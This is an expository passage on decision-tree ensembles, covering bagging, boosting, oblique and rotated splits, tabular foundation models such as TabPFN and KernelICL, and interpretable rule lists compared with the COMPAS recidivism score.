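Bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", makes trees differ by training each one on its own sample, drawn with replacement from the training cases. In each sample, some cases appear several times and about a third do not appear at all. CART's sensitivity to small changes in the data is a drawback for someone who wants to interpret one tree, but bagging depends on it.

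In 1996, Breiman compared single trees with bagged trees on seven data sets, and bagging reduced the error on all of them, by 6% to 43%. On an artificial waveform-recognition problem, the error fell from 29.1% to 19.3%, and the lowest possible error was 14%. On the diabetes data, it fell only from 25.3% to 23.9%. Breiman suspected that little improvement was possible there, since the best of 22 methods in another comparison had an error of 22.3%.

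Bagged trees can still be highly correlated. If one feature is much more informative than the others, nearly every tree will split on it first, whichever cases it is trained on. A random forest therefore also restricts each node to a few randomly chosen features, so that many trees have to split on a different feature first. This lowers the correlation but can make the individual trees weaker.

Breiman measured the trees' strength and correlation on sonar data with 60 features, varying the number of features available at each node from 1 to 50. Beyond about four, strength stopped rising but correlation continued to increase, and the forest slowly became less accurate. On a larger set of satellite images, both strength and correlation kept rising as more features became available, and the error fell slightly.

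### Boosting

Bagging and random features produce trees that do not depend on one another. In boosting, each tree is a response to the trees before it. AdaBoost, an early version by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, works as follows:

1. Give every training case the same weight and grow a tree.
2. Raise the weights of the cases that the tree misclassified, and grow the next tree on the reweighted data.
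3. Repeat, typically for dozens of trees or more.
4. Let the trees vote, giving each a weight of log((1 − e)/e), where e is its error on the weighted cases.

A tree with an error rate of 10% gets a weight of 2.2, and one with an error rate of 40% gets 0.4. Later methods, known as gradient boosting, fit each new tree to the remaining errors instead of reweighting the cases.

Adding trees together can represent a slanted boundary with relatively few tests, even if each tree contains only one. Suppose 49 such trees test whether x₂ is above 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 0.98, and each adds a point for class 1 if it is. Another 49 apply the same thresholds to x₁ and subtract a point. The total is positive when x₂ falls in a higher band than x₁ and negative when it falls in a lower one. It is zero only when both fall in the same band, which happens in 2% of the square. Predicting either class there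 gives an overall error of 1%.

For two features this is no better than one tree with 50 leaves, but the cost grows much more slowly as features are added. In Murthy and colleagues' ten-feature problem, which compares the sum of five features with the sum of five others, 49 thresholds per feature make 490 one-test trees. If the features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the error is about 0.7%. The sum avoids the huge staircase that a single axis-aligned tree would need, because it handles each feature separately, whereas the tree has to repeat its tests on one feature inside every box it has made with the others. (One-test trees cannot represent the checkerboard, where the effect of one feature depends on another, so most boosting programs use somewhat deeper trees.)

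Boosting gives more weight to cases that earlier trees misclassified, which becomes a weakness when some labels are wrong. AdaBoost keeps raising the weights of mislabelled cases because the trees' predictions keep disagreeing with the wrong labels. Breiman changed about 5% of the training labels at random in nine data sets. AdaBoost's error rate rose by 43% on breast cancer data and by 49% on the voting records of members of Congress, compared with 2% and 6% for a random forest. On the glass and E. coli data, AdaBoost's error rate rose by about as much as the forest's.

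### Breiman's forests with slanted splits

Since averaging already smooths the steps, oblique splits may add less to a forest than to a single tree. Breiman tested forests with oblique splits in 2001. At each node, his program picked three features at random, multiplied each by a random number between −1 and 1, and added them up. It made either two or eight such sums and split at the best threshold on any of them. The table gives error rates for some of the 19 data sets on which he tested both oblique and axis-aligned forests. The single-tree column gives the average error of the individual trees in the axis-aligned forest.

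| Data set | Single trees | Axis-aligned forest | Forest with weighted sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 19.8% | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| Sonar | 31.7% | 15.9% | 13.6% |
| Vehicle outlines | 33.1% | 25.8% | 23.1% |
| Types of glass | 36.9% | 20.6% | 24.4% |
| Liver disorders | 40.6% | 25.1% | 27.3% |
| Twonorm (artificial) | 24.7% | 3.9% | 3.8% |

The weighted sums gave a lower error on 13 of the 19 data sets and a higher one on five. The average error across all 19 fell from 25.1% for single trees to 12.1% for axis-aligned forests, and weighted sums lowered it by only another 0.3 points. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of voting, because forests use unpruned trees with a restricted choice of features. On the diabetes data, those trees had an error of 33.1%, compared with 25.3% for an ordinary CART tree.

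The clearest case is Twonorm, which consists of two overlapping clouds of points in 20 dimensions. The best boundary between them is a flat surface slanted equally against every feature. This should be about the worst possible boundary for axis-aligned splits, and the single trees did badly. But with only 300 training cases, the axis-aligned forest came within two percentage points of the lowest possible error of 2.3%, and splitting on weighted sums of features hardly improved on that.

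Oblique forests have no general advantage in theory either. O'Reilly and Tran (2024), in *Minimax Rates for High-Dimensional Random Tessellation Forests*, proved that forests with a wide range of split directions learn at the best possible worst-case rate, but axis-aligned Mondrian forests were already known to do so. O'Reilly later noted that such worst-case results show no benefit from slanting the splits, unlike the result for ridge functions.

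### Sparse sums of features

*Sparse Projection Oblique Randomer Forests* (Tomita, Browne and colleagues, 2020) introduced SPORF, a method that uses simpler sums than Breiman's. It gives nearly every feature a weight of zero and the rest a weight of +1 or −1, so a candidate split might use savings − debts, or income + savings − debts. The number of features varies among candidates, with an average of between one and five, so the program can still use single-feature splits where they work best.

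SPORF also solves a problem that ordinary forests cannot. Gérard Biau and colleagues devised it in 2008 using three squares of equal size. The middle square is a two-by-two checkerboard and the outer two have stripes. Splitting the stripes always scores better than splitting the checkerboard, so greedily built trees never divide the middle square. They get half of it wrong, and since it holds a third of the cases, the error cannot fall below 1/6. Adding trees does not help because every tree makes the same mistake. A single oblique split can partly separate the checkerboard's classes, and SPORF's error approached zero as the amount of data grew.

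Tomita and colleagues compared SPORF with ordinary random forests and other methods on 105 real data sets. They scored each method by the percentage of errors it avoided compared with guessing, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect method scores 100. SPORF ranked best overall, and its advantage over ordinary forests was statistically very clear on data sets with only numeric features. The advantage was much weaker on data sets with categorical features, such as occupation.

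A typical gain was tiny, however. Of the 104 data sets with individual scores, SPORF scored higher than the ordinary forest on 56, lower on 26 and the same on 22, and the median difference was 0.2 points. A few data sets account for most of the average gain:

| Data set | Ordinary forest | SPORF |
|---|---|---|
| Hill or valley | 12 | 100 |
| Hill or valley, with noise | 3 | 90 |
| Balance scale | 77 | 94 |
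| Chess endgames | 78 | 84 |
| Adult income | 82 | 82 |
| Steel plate faults | 69 | 68 |
| Parkinson's disease | 75 | 69 |

In the hill-or-valley data, each case is a curve of 100 points, and the task is to tell whether it has a bump or a dip. The height of any one point is almost no help, because the curves differ greatly in overall level, but the difference between two points can be enough to decide. The balance-scale data, where oblique splits had already helped single trees most, also depend on a comparison. In both data sets the features are in the same units, so adding and subtracting them makes sense. Averaging trees cannot make up for the lack of such comparisons when no single feature gives the trees a useful first split.

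Breiman's sums sometimes reduced accuracy where SPORF did not. Tomita and colleagues made an artificial problem with six features in which the class depends only on whether each feature is positive or negative, so single-feature splits are ideal. Breiman's method was much less accurate than an ordinary forest on this problem, while SPORF matched the ordinary forest. But SPORF will not find a boundary that depends on a combination of many features.

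### Rotating the data before growing the forest

SPORF tries random directions at every node. Rauniyar (2025), in *Jacobian Aligned Random Forests*, proposed finding useful directions once, before growing the forest:

1. Train a small ordinary forest.
2. Take a sample of the training cases and change each feature slightly, up and down, recording how much the forest's predicted probability changes. This gives a list of slopes, g, for each case.
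3. Multiply every pair of slopes in each list, and average the products over the cases to get a table of numbers, H.
4. Multiply the original data by H to get new columns, and train an ordinary forest on those.

On the diagonal, raising x₂ increases the probability of class 1 by as much as raising x₁ reduces it. The slopes are therefore proportional to −1 and 1, and the new columns are proportional to x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ (ignoring a small adjustment for numerical stability). A single threshold on either column separates the classes, so the method produces the column a person would have added by hand.

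Because H is an average over all the data, the method works best when the boundary slants the same way everywhere. If half of a boundary rises at 45 degrees and the other half falls at 45 degrees, the products of x₁'s slope and x₂'s slope cancel, and H leaves the data unchanged except for scale. Rauniyar acknowledges that a single transformation may work poorly when the boundary varies from place to place.

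Rauniyar tested the method on 15 classification data sets and scored it with Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, again scaled so that a perfect score is 100. The new forests averaged 81.0, compared with 72.3 for SPORF and 70.4 for ordinary forests. They scored best on 12 data sets. The exceptions were satellite images, telescope data and vehicle outlines, where an ordinary forest scored 90 and the new method 89. The new forests took a median of 25 seconds to train, compared with 15 for ordinary forests and 45 for SPORF.

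The gain may be smaller than this. When Rauniyar removed the transformation, which should leave an ordinary forest, the average score fell by only 3.6 points, but the difference in the main comparison was 10.6. Rauniyar's scores for ordinary forests also disagree with earlier work. On the letters data, Rauniyar's forest scored 79.5, while Tomita and colleagues' scored 96.4. On vehicle outlines, Rauniyar's scored 90 and theirs scored 68. Rauniyar trained on only half of each data set, which might lower the score on letters a little but cannot explain a much higher score on vehicles.

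### Turning a forest back into one tree

Nobody can read hundreds of trees, and each tree is too inaccurate to summarize the forest well. Breiman called a forest "impenetrable" and suggested learning from it indirectly, with the same shuffling test he used on the hepatitis data. When the task was to predict the party of members of Congress from 16 votes, shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error rate. Breiman then trained a forest on that vote alone and got an error of 4.3%, about the same as with all 16. A yes-or-no feature allows only one split, so in this case the forest led to a model that anyone can read.

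Few data sets are that simple, so researchers have tried to compress the whole forest into one tree. Breiman and Nong Shang proposed "born-again trees" in 1996. They used an ensemble to label many artificial cases, then grew a single tree on them. This gives the tree as much data as it needs, but the tree still has no better way to draw slanted boundaries, so a close copy of the forest may be very large.

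Thibaut Vidal and Maximilian Schiffer (2020) used dynamic programming to find the smallest single tree that makes the same prediction as a forest for every possible case. The thresholds of all the forest's trees together divide the possible cases into a grid of boxes, and the forest's vote is constant within each box, so the single tree has to match the vote in every box. On six data sets, they started with forests of ten trees, each at most three levels deep, with about 51 leaves in total. The equivalent single trees averaged about 567 leaves. Many of these leaves covered combinations of feature values that did not occur in the training data. Removing splits with no training cases on one side reduced the average to about 33 leaves, but the pruned trees no longer matched the forest everywhere.

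An exact copy of the 100 staircases on the diagonal would be larger still. Each tree makes four vertical cuts, for 400 in total. At each cut, one tree's step jumps from below the diagonal to above it, which moves the majority's boundary slightly. The copy therefore needs about 401 strips with two leaves each, or roughly 800 leaves and a depth of at least ten. A 50-leaf tree would be just as accurate, because most of the copy's leaves only reproduce small random wobbles in the vote.

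## Rotating the features of real data sets

Rauniyar transformed data sets to give trees better columns to split on. Earlier, in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (2022), Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux had done roughly the opposite by rotating real data sets at random, so that every new column was a mixture of the old ones. They measured how much accuracy each kind of model lost.

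### The benchmark

The test was part of a larger comparison between tree ensembles and neural networks. Grinsztajn and colleagues collected 45 data sets, mostly from the public repository OpenML, on subjects such as house prices, credit and electricity. Each data set had to have at least about 3,000 rows and at least four features, and the features had to measure different kinds of things. They limited the training data to 10,000 rows and reduced every classification task to two equally common classes.

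Three of the models were tree ensembles: a random forest with 250 trees and two boosting programs with up to 1,000 trees each. The other four were neural networks, of which the Resnet and the FT Transformer matter most here. The Resnet passes the data through layers that each compute weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. The FT Transformer converts each feature separately into a list of numbers before combining the features.

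All these models have settings that affect accuracy, such as the depth of the trees or the learning rate of a network. Grinsztajn and colleagues tried about 400 random combinations of settings for each model on each data set and kept the one that did best on validation data.

The tree ensembles came out ahead no matter how many of those trials were counted. They kept most of their lead when all the features were numeric, and they needed much less computing time. A more sophisticated way of choosing the settings did not change the ranking of the models.

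### What a rotation does to a simple rule

Suppose a table has two features, age and savings, both rescaled so that the average is 0 and the typical spread is 1. Rotating the data by 45 degrees gives two new columns:

u = (age + savings)/√2
v = (savings − age)/√2

The rotation loses no information, since it can be reversed, and it preserves the distance between any two people. But the rule "older than average" changes from a single threshold on age to u > v, which is the same diagonal problem as in the unit square.

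When a data set has 20 features, a random rotation turns every column into a mix of all 20. A rule that used only age then depends on all 20 new columns, and a tree that splits on one column at a time needs a huge number of splits to approximate it.

A learning method is rotation-invariant if rotating both the training and test data leaves its predictions unchanged. A Resnet should be nearly rotation-invariant. Its first layer computes weighted sums of the columns, and any weighted sum of the original columns is also a weighted sum of the rotated ones. Its random starting weights also have almost no preferred direction.

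### The order reverses

Grinsztajn and colleagues rotated 14 two-class data sets with numeric features, after giving every feature a bell-shaped distribution so that differences in units would not matter. They rescaled the results for each data set so that 1 is the accuracy of the best model and 0 is an accuracy near the bottom of the range. The table gives scores calculated from their regression analysis. The scores themselves depend on which data set the regression uses as its reference, but the differences between models are averages over all the data sets.

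| Model | Original columns | Rotated columns | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.26 |
| Random forest | 0.88 | 0.65 | −0.22 |
| FT Transformer | 0.80 | 0.72 | −0.09 |
| Resnet | 0.76 | 0.73 | −0.02 |

The tree ensembles fell from the top two places to the bottom two, and the Resnet rose from last to first. The effect on ordinary accuracy varied greatly between data sets. On one, every model scored about 76% with or without the rotation, while on another the scores ranged from about 80% to 95%.

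The rotated tables contained the same information as the originals, so the trees' advantage must have depended on the original columns. People record age or weight because each means something by itself, and a threshold on one of them is often a sensible rule. This agrees with Setzu and Ruggieri's finding that combining pairs of features seldom helped much.

Trees can do badly on random mixtures of features and still benefit from well-chosen ones, so the experiment does not show that the original columns are the best possible. A random mixture of 20 features is very unlikely to be as useful as savings minus debts. The benchmark also left out tables whose columns record the same signal from different sensors, which resemble the hill-or-valley curves on which SPORF gained most.

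### Irrelevant features

Many features in a typical table contribute almost nothing to a model's accuracy. When Grinsztajn and colleagues removed the less important half of the features, boosted trees lost little accuracy. Boosted trees trained only on the removed half did poorly, so most of those features were uninformative and not just duplicates of the others.

Irrelevant features are a particular problem for rotation-invariant methods. Andrew Ng proved in 2004 that, in the worst case, the number of training cases these methods need grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant features.

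To see why, suppose that the class depends only on whether one feature exceeds a threshold, and that 1,000 other features have no effect. A program that checks one feature at a time can find the right one with very few cases. With ten cases of each class, the chance that some threshold on a given irrelevant feature separates the classes perfectly is 2 in 184,756. The chance that this happens for any of the 1,000 is therefore about 1%. With a million irrelevant features, 15 cases of each class are enough to keep the chance at about 1%. (Placing the threshold precisely takes more cases, but their number doesn't depend on the irrelevant features.)

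A rotation-invariant method cannot take this shortcut, because it treats a boundary that follows an axis the same as one at any other angle. It has to choose among flat boundaries in every direction of a 1,001-dimensional space. With 1,000 cases, some flat boundary will fit any set of labels, unless the cases line up in an unusual way. A good fit to the training data is therefore weak evidence that the boundary's direction is right until there are more cases than features.

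Grinsztajn and colleagues tested this by adding columns of random numbers. According to their regression, adding one random column per feature lowered the Resnet's score by 0.26, compared with 0.10 to 0.12 for the FT Transformer and the two kinds of tree ensemble. Removing the less important half of the features reduced the lead of boosted trees over the Resnet from about 0.24 to 0.13.

Removing half the features before the rotation also reduced the damage from rotating by about 0.05 on the same scale, but most of the damage remained. Some reduction is expected if part of the damage comes from mixing useless columns into useful ones.

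Ng's theorem explains the direction of these results better than their size. It describes the worst case, and the 14 data sets had 5 to 50 features and more than a hundred rows per feature. That could have been enough data even for a method that needs rows in proportion to the number of features.

Rotation invariance also cannot explain all of the trees' lead. The FT Transformer treats features separately and handled random columns about as well as the trees did, but it was less accurate on the original data.

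### Jagged patterns

Another test suggests why. Grinsztajn and colleagues replaced each training label with a weighted average of the labels of similar cases, which blurs any sharp or narrow pattern. They left the test labels unchanged. They used only the five most important features of each data set, because this kind of averaging works badly with many features.

The blurring hurt the tree ensembles more than the networks. With no blurring, boosted trees were about 0.07 ahead of the FT Transformer and 0.11 ahead of the Resnet. With the strongest blurring, their lead over the FT Transformer was gone and their lead over the Resnet was about 0.03. Much of the trees' advantage on these five features therefore came from sharp patterns that the networks had not learned.

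For example, using only the two most important features of the electricity data, one of them the date, a forest with default settings got 85% of test cases right and a simple neural network got 80%. The forest's predictions changed abruptly several times along the date axis, and the network's did not. A tree can make such a jump with one split, whereas neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first. Grinsztajn and colleagues found it hard, though not impossible, to choose settings that let a network learn these patterns.

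### Why this is not evidence for small trees

The winning models in the benchmark were ensembles of hundreds of trees. The rotation test therefore supports using axis-aligned splits as components of accurate models, but it provides no evidence about the accuracy of a single tree with a few splits.

Grinsztajn and colleagues found that depth was among the settings most strongly associated with the accuracy of tree ensembles. In forests, trees without a depth limit were associated with a score about 0.4 higher than trees of depth three, on the same common scale. One likely reason is that the patterns in the data have sharp jumps, and a tree needs extra splits to fit each one.

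The choice of data sets also makes the benchmark a poor guide to how well a readable model can do. Grinsztajn and colleagues dropped a data set as "too easy" if a simple model scored within 5%, in relative terms, of both a default Resnet and a default boosting program. The simple model was a single tree or a linear or logistic regression, whichever did better. If both stronger models were 90% accurate, a single tree with 86% accuracy would have excluded the data set.

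They compared their selection with three earlier collections and counted the reasons for leaving data sets out:

| Earlier collection | Data sets | Too small | Too easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenML-CC18 | 72 | 50 | 12 |
| AutoML benchmark, classification | 71 | 31 | 22 |
| AutoML benchmark, regression | 32 | 11 | 6 |

The paper listed small data sets only as too small, even if they were also easy. Among the data sets that were large enough, more than half in each classification collection were too easy, as were about 30% in the regression collection. These shares may be too low, because the counts may leave out data sets where only a single tree came close. The first version of the paper, *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022), used only linear and logistic regression as the simple models, and the appendix with these counts still describes the filter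 that way.

The filter made sense for the original purpose. If a simple model nearly matches a powerful one, both may be close to the best possible accuracy, and the data set can't show which powerful model is better. But the filter removed the data sets where a readable model would lose little accuracy, so an average over the remaining 45 would overstate the accuracy lost by choosing a transparent model.

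### Foundation models overtake boosted trees

Neural networks have since overtaken tree ensembles on the main benchmarks. The networks that did so are tabular foundation models, which learn from many tables in advance and can then predict on a new table without retraining. The best-known family is TabPFN, which first appeared in 2022. It works as follows:

1. The developers generate a huge number of artificial tables, using random models of how some columns cause others.
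2. They train a network to predict missing labels in each table from the rows that have labels.
3. A user gives the finished network a real table, including both the labelled rows and the new ones.
4. The network predicts the new labels in a single pass, without changing any of its weights.

The original TabPFN could handle 1,000 rows and 100 features. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the company that develops the models, the version released in September 2026 can handle a million rows and 6,000 features. (Grinsztajn was the first author of the report on an intermediate version, TabPFN-2.5.)

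Much of the evidence comes from TabArena, a benchmark with a public leaderboard that its organisers keep updating. They chose 51 data sets from 1,053 candidates and ran about 25 million experiments. At the benchmark's launch, *TabArena* (2025) reported that neural networks, including foundation models on small data sets, did about as well as boosted trees or better. By February 2026, *TabICLv2*, a paper by the developers of a competing foundation model, stated that such models had "dethroned" boosted trees.

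The lead had grown by September 2026, when the most accurate version of TabPFN-3.5 ranked first of 89 methods on TabArena and beat the best method that was not a foundation model on 96% of the train-test splits. Every method in the top ten was either a foundation model or an automated system that tunes and combines many models.

These figures come from the company that sells the model. *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* also notes that people from the lab behind TabPFN help to run TabArena, though it does not suggest any impropriety. Results from other sources also favor foundation models. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* describes a benchmark of 189 classification tasks by another company, Neuralk AI, in which recent foundation models had a win rate of about 83%. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the earlier TabPFN-3 did better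 than CatBoost, a leading program for boosted trees, on 13 of 14 data sets about loan defaults and six of seven about how much money lenders lose after a default.

Win rates show which model is ahead but not by how much. A foundation model could win nearly every comparison by a margin too small to matter to a lender.

The advantage is also less secure when new cases differ systematically from the training data. The BeyondArena benchmark includes tasks such as making predictions for a hospital absent from the training data or for a later period. TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall, but carefully tuned and combined conventional neural networks did best on these tasks and on very large tables. Prior Labs found that TabPFN-3.5 matched the best conventional methods on both kinds of task when tables had up to 100,000 rows.

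### Whether the new models use the feature axes

Tabular foundation models treat columns as separate units, as trees do. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examines how three of them work internally. One of these, TabPFNv2, processes every cell separately, alternating between comparisons within a column and within a row. The order of the columns hardly matters, since accuracy stayed about the same when Biloš and colleagues removed the parts of the models that mark a column's position.

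TabPFN-3.5 goes further in this direction. Its inputs for each cell include the value's rank among the training values in the same column. Replacing income with its logarithm changes neither those ranks nor the ways a tree can divide the training cases. The network also receives the values themselves, so it can still use the size of a difference. It passes them through waves of different frequencies, which helps it notice small differences. Grinsztajn and colleagues suggested in 2022 that such encodings might help networks learn jagged patterns.

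An experiment with images and text confirms that rotation affects these models. *RoFE* (Qiao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used separate networks to turn each image or text into hundreds of numbers, then compressed these into columns ordered from the most variable to the least. Foundation models rescale every column to the same spread, so the last columns, which were mostly noise, counted as much as the first.

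Randomly rotating the columns before rescaling them spread the variation almost evenly among them. With 50 labelled images per class, this raised the average score on 24 image tasks from 75.2 to 77.9, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. With all the available labels, the rotated and unrotated versions both averaged 84.3. A rotation-invariant method would have made the same predictions with or without the rotation.

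Rotation helped here, whereas it hurt the trees in 2022. The difference fits the explanation based on meaning, since no one would set a threshold on a single column of a compressed image. Qiao and colleagues left ordinary table columns unrotated where the data included them, so their results don't show how much accuracy a foundation model would lose if someone rotated a table of ages and incomes.

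### Showing which past cases count

TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million parameters, so no one can follow its calculations. But some foundation models behave in ways that are simple to describe. Biloš and colleagues found that TabPFNv2 acts much like a weighted vote among the training rows, with most of the weight on a few of them. When they forced the model to weight all rows equally at the layer where this vote takes place, its accuracy fell from 87% to 49%. TabICLv2 instead behaves as if it calculated an average position for each class and assigned each new case to the nearest one. Replacing the model's final step with that rule lowered accuracy by only about one point.

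KernelICL makes the vote explicit. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, took the foundation model TabICL, which turns each row into a list of 512 numbers, and replaced its final layer with a fixed formula:

prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Here y₁ to yₙ are the labels of the training cases, and the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1. In one version, a case's weight is proportional to e^(−γd²), where d is its distance from the new case and γ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Another version gives equal weight to a chosen number of nearest cases and none to the rest. Both versions use distances between the lists of numbers that the network produces, after a further adjustment learned in training, rather than distances between the original features.

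Suppose KernelICL bases a decision on four past applicants with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the third was refused credit. The predicted chance of approval is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8. A loan officer can check whether all four files are relevant. This is impractical if the weights are spread over thousands of applicants, so Miftachov and colleagues also measure how many cases effectively contribute. Users can adjust the formula to concentrate the weight on fewer cases, though this sometimes reduces accuracy.

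On 55 data sets, KernelICL was about as accurate as existing tabular foundation models, so making the last step transparent sacrificed little accuracy. But the network still determines which past applicants count as similar, and the officer can't see why those four do.

The same formula describes an ordinary decision tree, which gives equal weight to the training cases in the same leaf and zero weight to the others. Unlike KernelICL's, a tree's definition of similarity is readable, because two applicants are similar if they get the same answers to the same few tests. By Lipton's standard, a person could simulate KernelICL's final average but not the calculation of its weights.

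### A separate linear rule for each case

Other researchers have tried to recover the role of the features. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, introduced a method called TICL³, which uses TabICLv2 as a guide but makes the prediction with a weighted sum:

1. Fit one linear model to the foundation model's predictions for the whole training set.
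2. For a new case, find the training cases that the foundation model represents most similarly.
3. Fit a second linear model to the errors that the first one makes on those cases.
4. Add the two models together, and use the combined weights to score the new case.

The result shows how much each feature raises or lowers the score, and these contributions plus a starting value add up exactly to the score. A penalty pushes many of the weights to zero. Across 386 evaluations on classification benchmarks, TICL³ was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2 itself, and it did better than CatBoost in 266 of them.

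This avoids part of Rudin's objection to surrogate models, because the weighted sum produces the prediction and so cannot differ from it. But each applicant gets a different sum, so the same income may count by different amounts for two people. Eisenberg and colleagues also acknowledge that the contributions don't explain how the features influenced the choice of similar cases or the fitted weights. A regulator could check any single decision, but would not have one fixed rule to check for the whole bank, as they would with a small tree.

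## Predicting rearrest with a few simple rules

A fixed rule that anyone can check is especially valuable when a prediction may affect someone's freedom. Courts and parole boards in the United States use risk scores to estimate who will offend again. One of the most widely used is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). Its owner, Equivant, keeps the formula secret. Researchers have used data from one Florida county to compare COMPAS with rules short enough to memorise.

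### The Broward County data

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, and checked which of them faced new charges within two years. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, COMPAS draws on 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents ever went to prison. Scores of 1–4 count as low risk, 5–7 as medium and 8–10 as high. ProPublica treated a medium or high score as a prediction of a new charge.

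In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues used the 6,907 records with no missing data. In 46% of them the person faced a new charge, so predicting "no" for everyone would be right 54% of the time. That 54% is probably too low, because *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had misapplied its two-year cut-off and kept too many people with new charges.

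### A rule list with three features

Angelino's group, which included Rudin, wrote a program called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists). This is a typical result:

```
If aged 18-20 and male                          -> new charge
Else if aged 21-22 with 2-3 prior convictions   -> new charge
Else if more than 3 prior convictions           -> new charge
Else                                            -> no new charge
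```

A 22-year-old man with two prior convictions is too old for the first rule but fits the second, so the list predicts a new charge. A year later, with the same record, he would reach the last line, which predicts no new charge.

A rule list is a narrow decision tree in which one branch of each test ends immediately in a leaf and the other leads to the next test. The loan tree at the start has this shape too. Two of the tests above join two conditions with "and", so a tree that tests one feature at a time needs five tests, six leaves and a depth of four to make the same predictions.

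CORELS combined 13 yes-or-no features, such as "aged 18–20", into about 122 possible conditions. It then looked for the rule list with the lowest training error plus a penalty of 0.005 per rule. With 6,217 people in each training set, an extra rule had to prevent more than 31 errors to be worth including. Like GOSDT, CORELS uses bounds to discard most candidates and proves that the list it returns is optimal for its objective. In ten rounds of cross-validation, it found this list or a close variant seven times. The other three times it added a rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three convictions.

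The lists were right for 66.5% of the test cases and COMPAS for 66.0%, a difference of about 35 people out of 6,907. Accuracy varied by 1.8 points between test groups, which is about what chance alone would produce in groups of 692. Other methods, including random forests, boosted trees, CART and logistic regression, did not differ significantly from the rule lists in accuracy either.

Angelino and colleagues ran most of the competing programs with default settings, so tuning might have improved them slightly. COMPAS was also at a disadvantage because CORELS learned from outcomes in the same county.

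### Two features, and untrained people

When CORELS could use only age and prior convictions, it found the same list in all ten rounds. The list predicts a new charge for anyone with more than three convictions, and for anyone under 25 with two or three. It was again about as accurate as COMPAS.

In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College used the same two features in a logistic regression, which divides people by a weighted sum of age and convictions. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that this model also performed almost identically to COMPAS. On a chart of age against convictions, the regression's boundary is a slanted line, while the CORELS boundary is a staircase with a single step. Choosing an oblique split over axis-aligned ones therefore made little difference to performance, though the rule list is easier to apply because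 it needs no arithmetic.

Dressel and Farid also asked 400 people online to judge 50 defendants each from short descriptions. The descriptions covered 1,000 defendants, so 20 people judged each one. Individuals were right 62% of the time on average. The pooled judgments were right 67% of the time, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS on the same defendants, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

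Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues argued in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that the conditions had been too easy, because the descriptions contained only facts relevant to risk and participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with 645 people and varied these conditions. They got nearly the same result on the original task, even without feedback.

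| Study | Defendants | COMPAS | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelino and colleagues | 6,907 | 66.0% | Rule list with three features: 66.5% |
| Dressel and Farid | 7,214 | 65.4% | Weighted sum of seven features: 66.6% |
| Dressel and Farid | 1,000 | 65.2% | Pooled judgments of 20 people: 67% |
| Lin and colleagues | 1,000 | 65% | One person, with feedback: 64% |
| Lin and colleagues | 1,000 | 65% | Weighted sum of the described features: 68% |

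People did much worse at predicting arrests for violent crime, which only 11% of the defendants went on to face. Without feedback, they were right 60% of the time, compared with 89% for COMPAS. (Predicting "no" for everyone would also have been right 89% of the time.) How well untrained people predict therefore depends on the task. This matters because some legal commentators cite people's good performance to argue that courts don't need risk tools, an argument that *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* discusses. The short rules don't depend on human judgment in the same way, but they succeed only if a few recorded features contain most of the available information.

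### How noise shrinks the gap between models

Two people of the same age with the same record can have different outcomes. One may be rearrested and the other not, perhaps because only one of them finds a job. If 65% of the people with a certain set of features will face a new charge, the best prediction for all of them is "yes", which is wrong for 35%. A more complex model can't do better without more information. Researchers call this unpredictable part of the outcome noise.

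Noise also reduces the differences between models. Suppose a rule has an error rate of e when every label is correct, and chance then reverses each label with probability ρ. The rule is now wrong if it was right and the label changed, or if it was wrong and the label stayed the same. Its new error rate is

(1 − e)ρ + e(1 − ρ) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

The difference between any two rules is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. The table compares a complex rule that is perfect on the correct labels with a simple one that gets 10% of them wrong.

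| Labels reversed | Complex rule's error | Simple rule's error | Difference | Variance of simple rule's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% | 10 points | 0.09 |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 8 points | 0.15 |
| 20% | 20% | 26% | 6 points | 0.19 |
| 30% | 30% | 34% | 4 points | 0.22 |

The same arithmetic applies to the diagonal boundary in the unit square. With correct labels, the best axis-aligned tree with eight leaves misclassifies 6.25% of the square, and a single oblique split misclassifies none of it. If 30% of the labels are flipped at random, the tree's error rate is 32.5% and the oblique split's is 30%, so the gap between them shrinks from 6.25 percentage points to 2.5.

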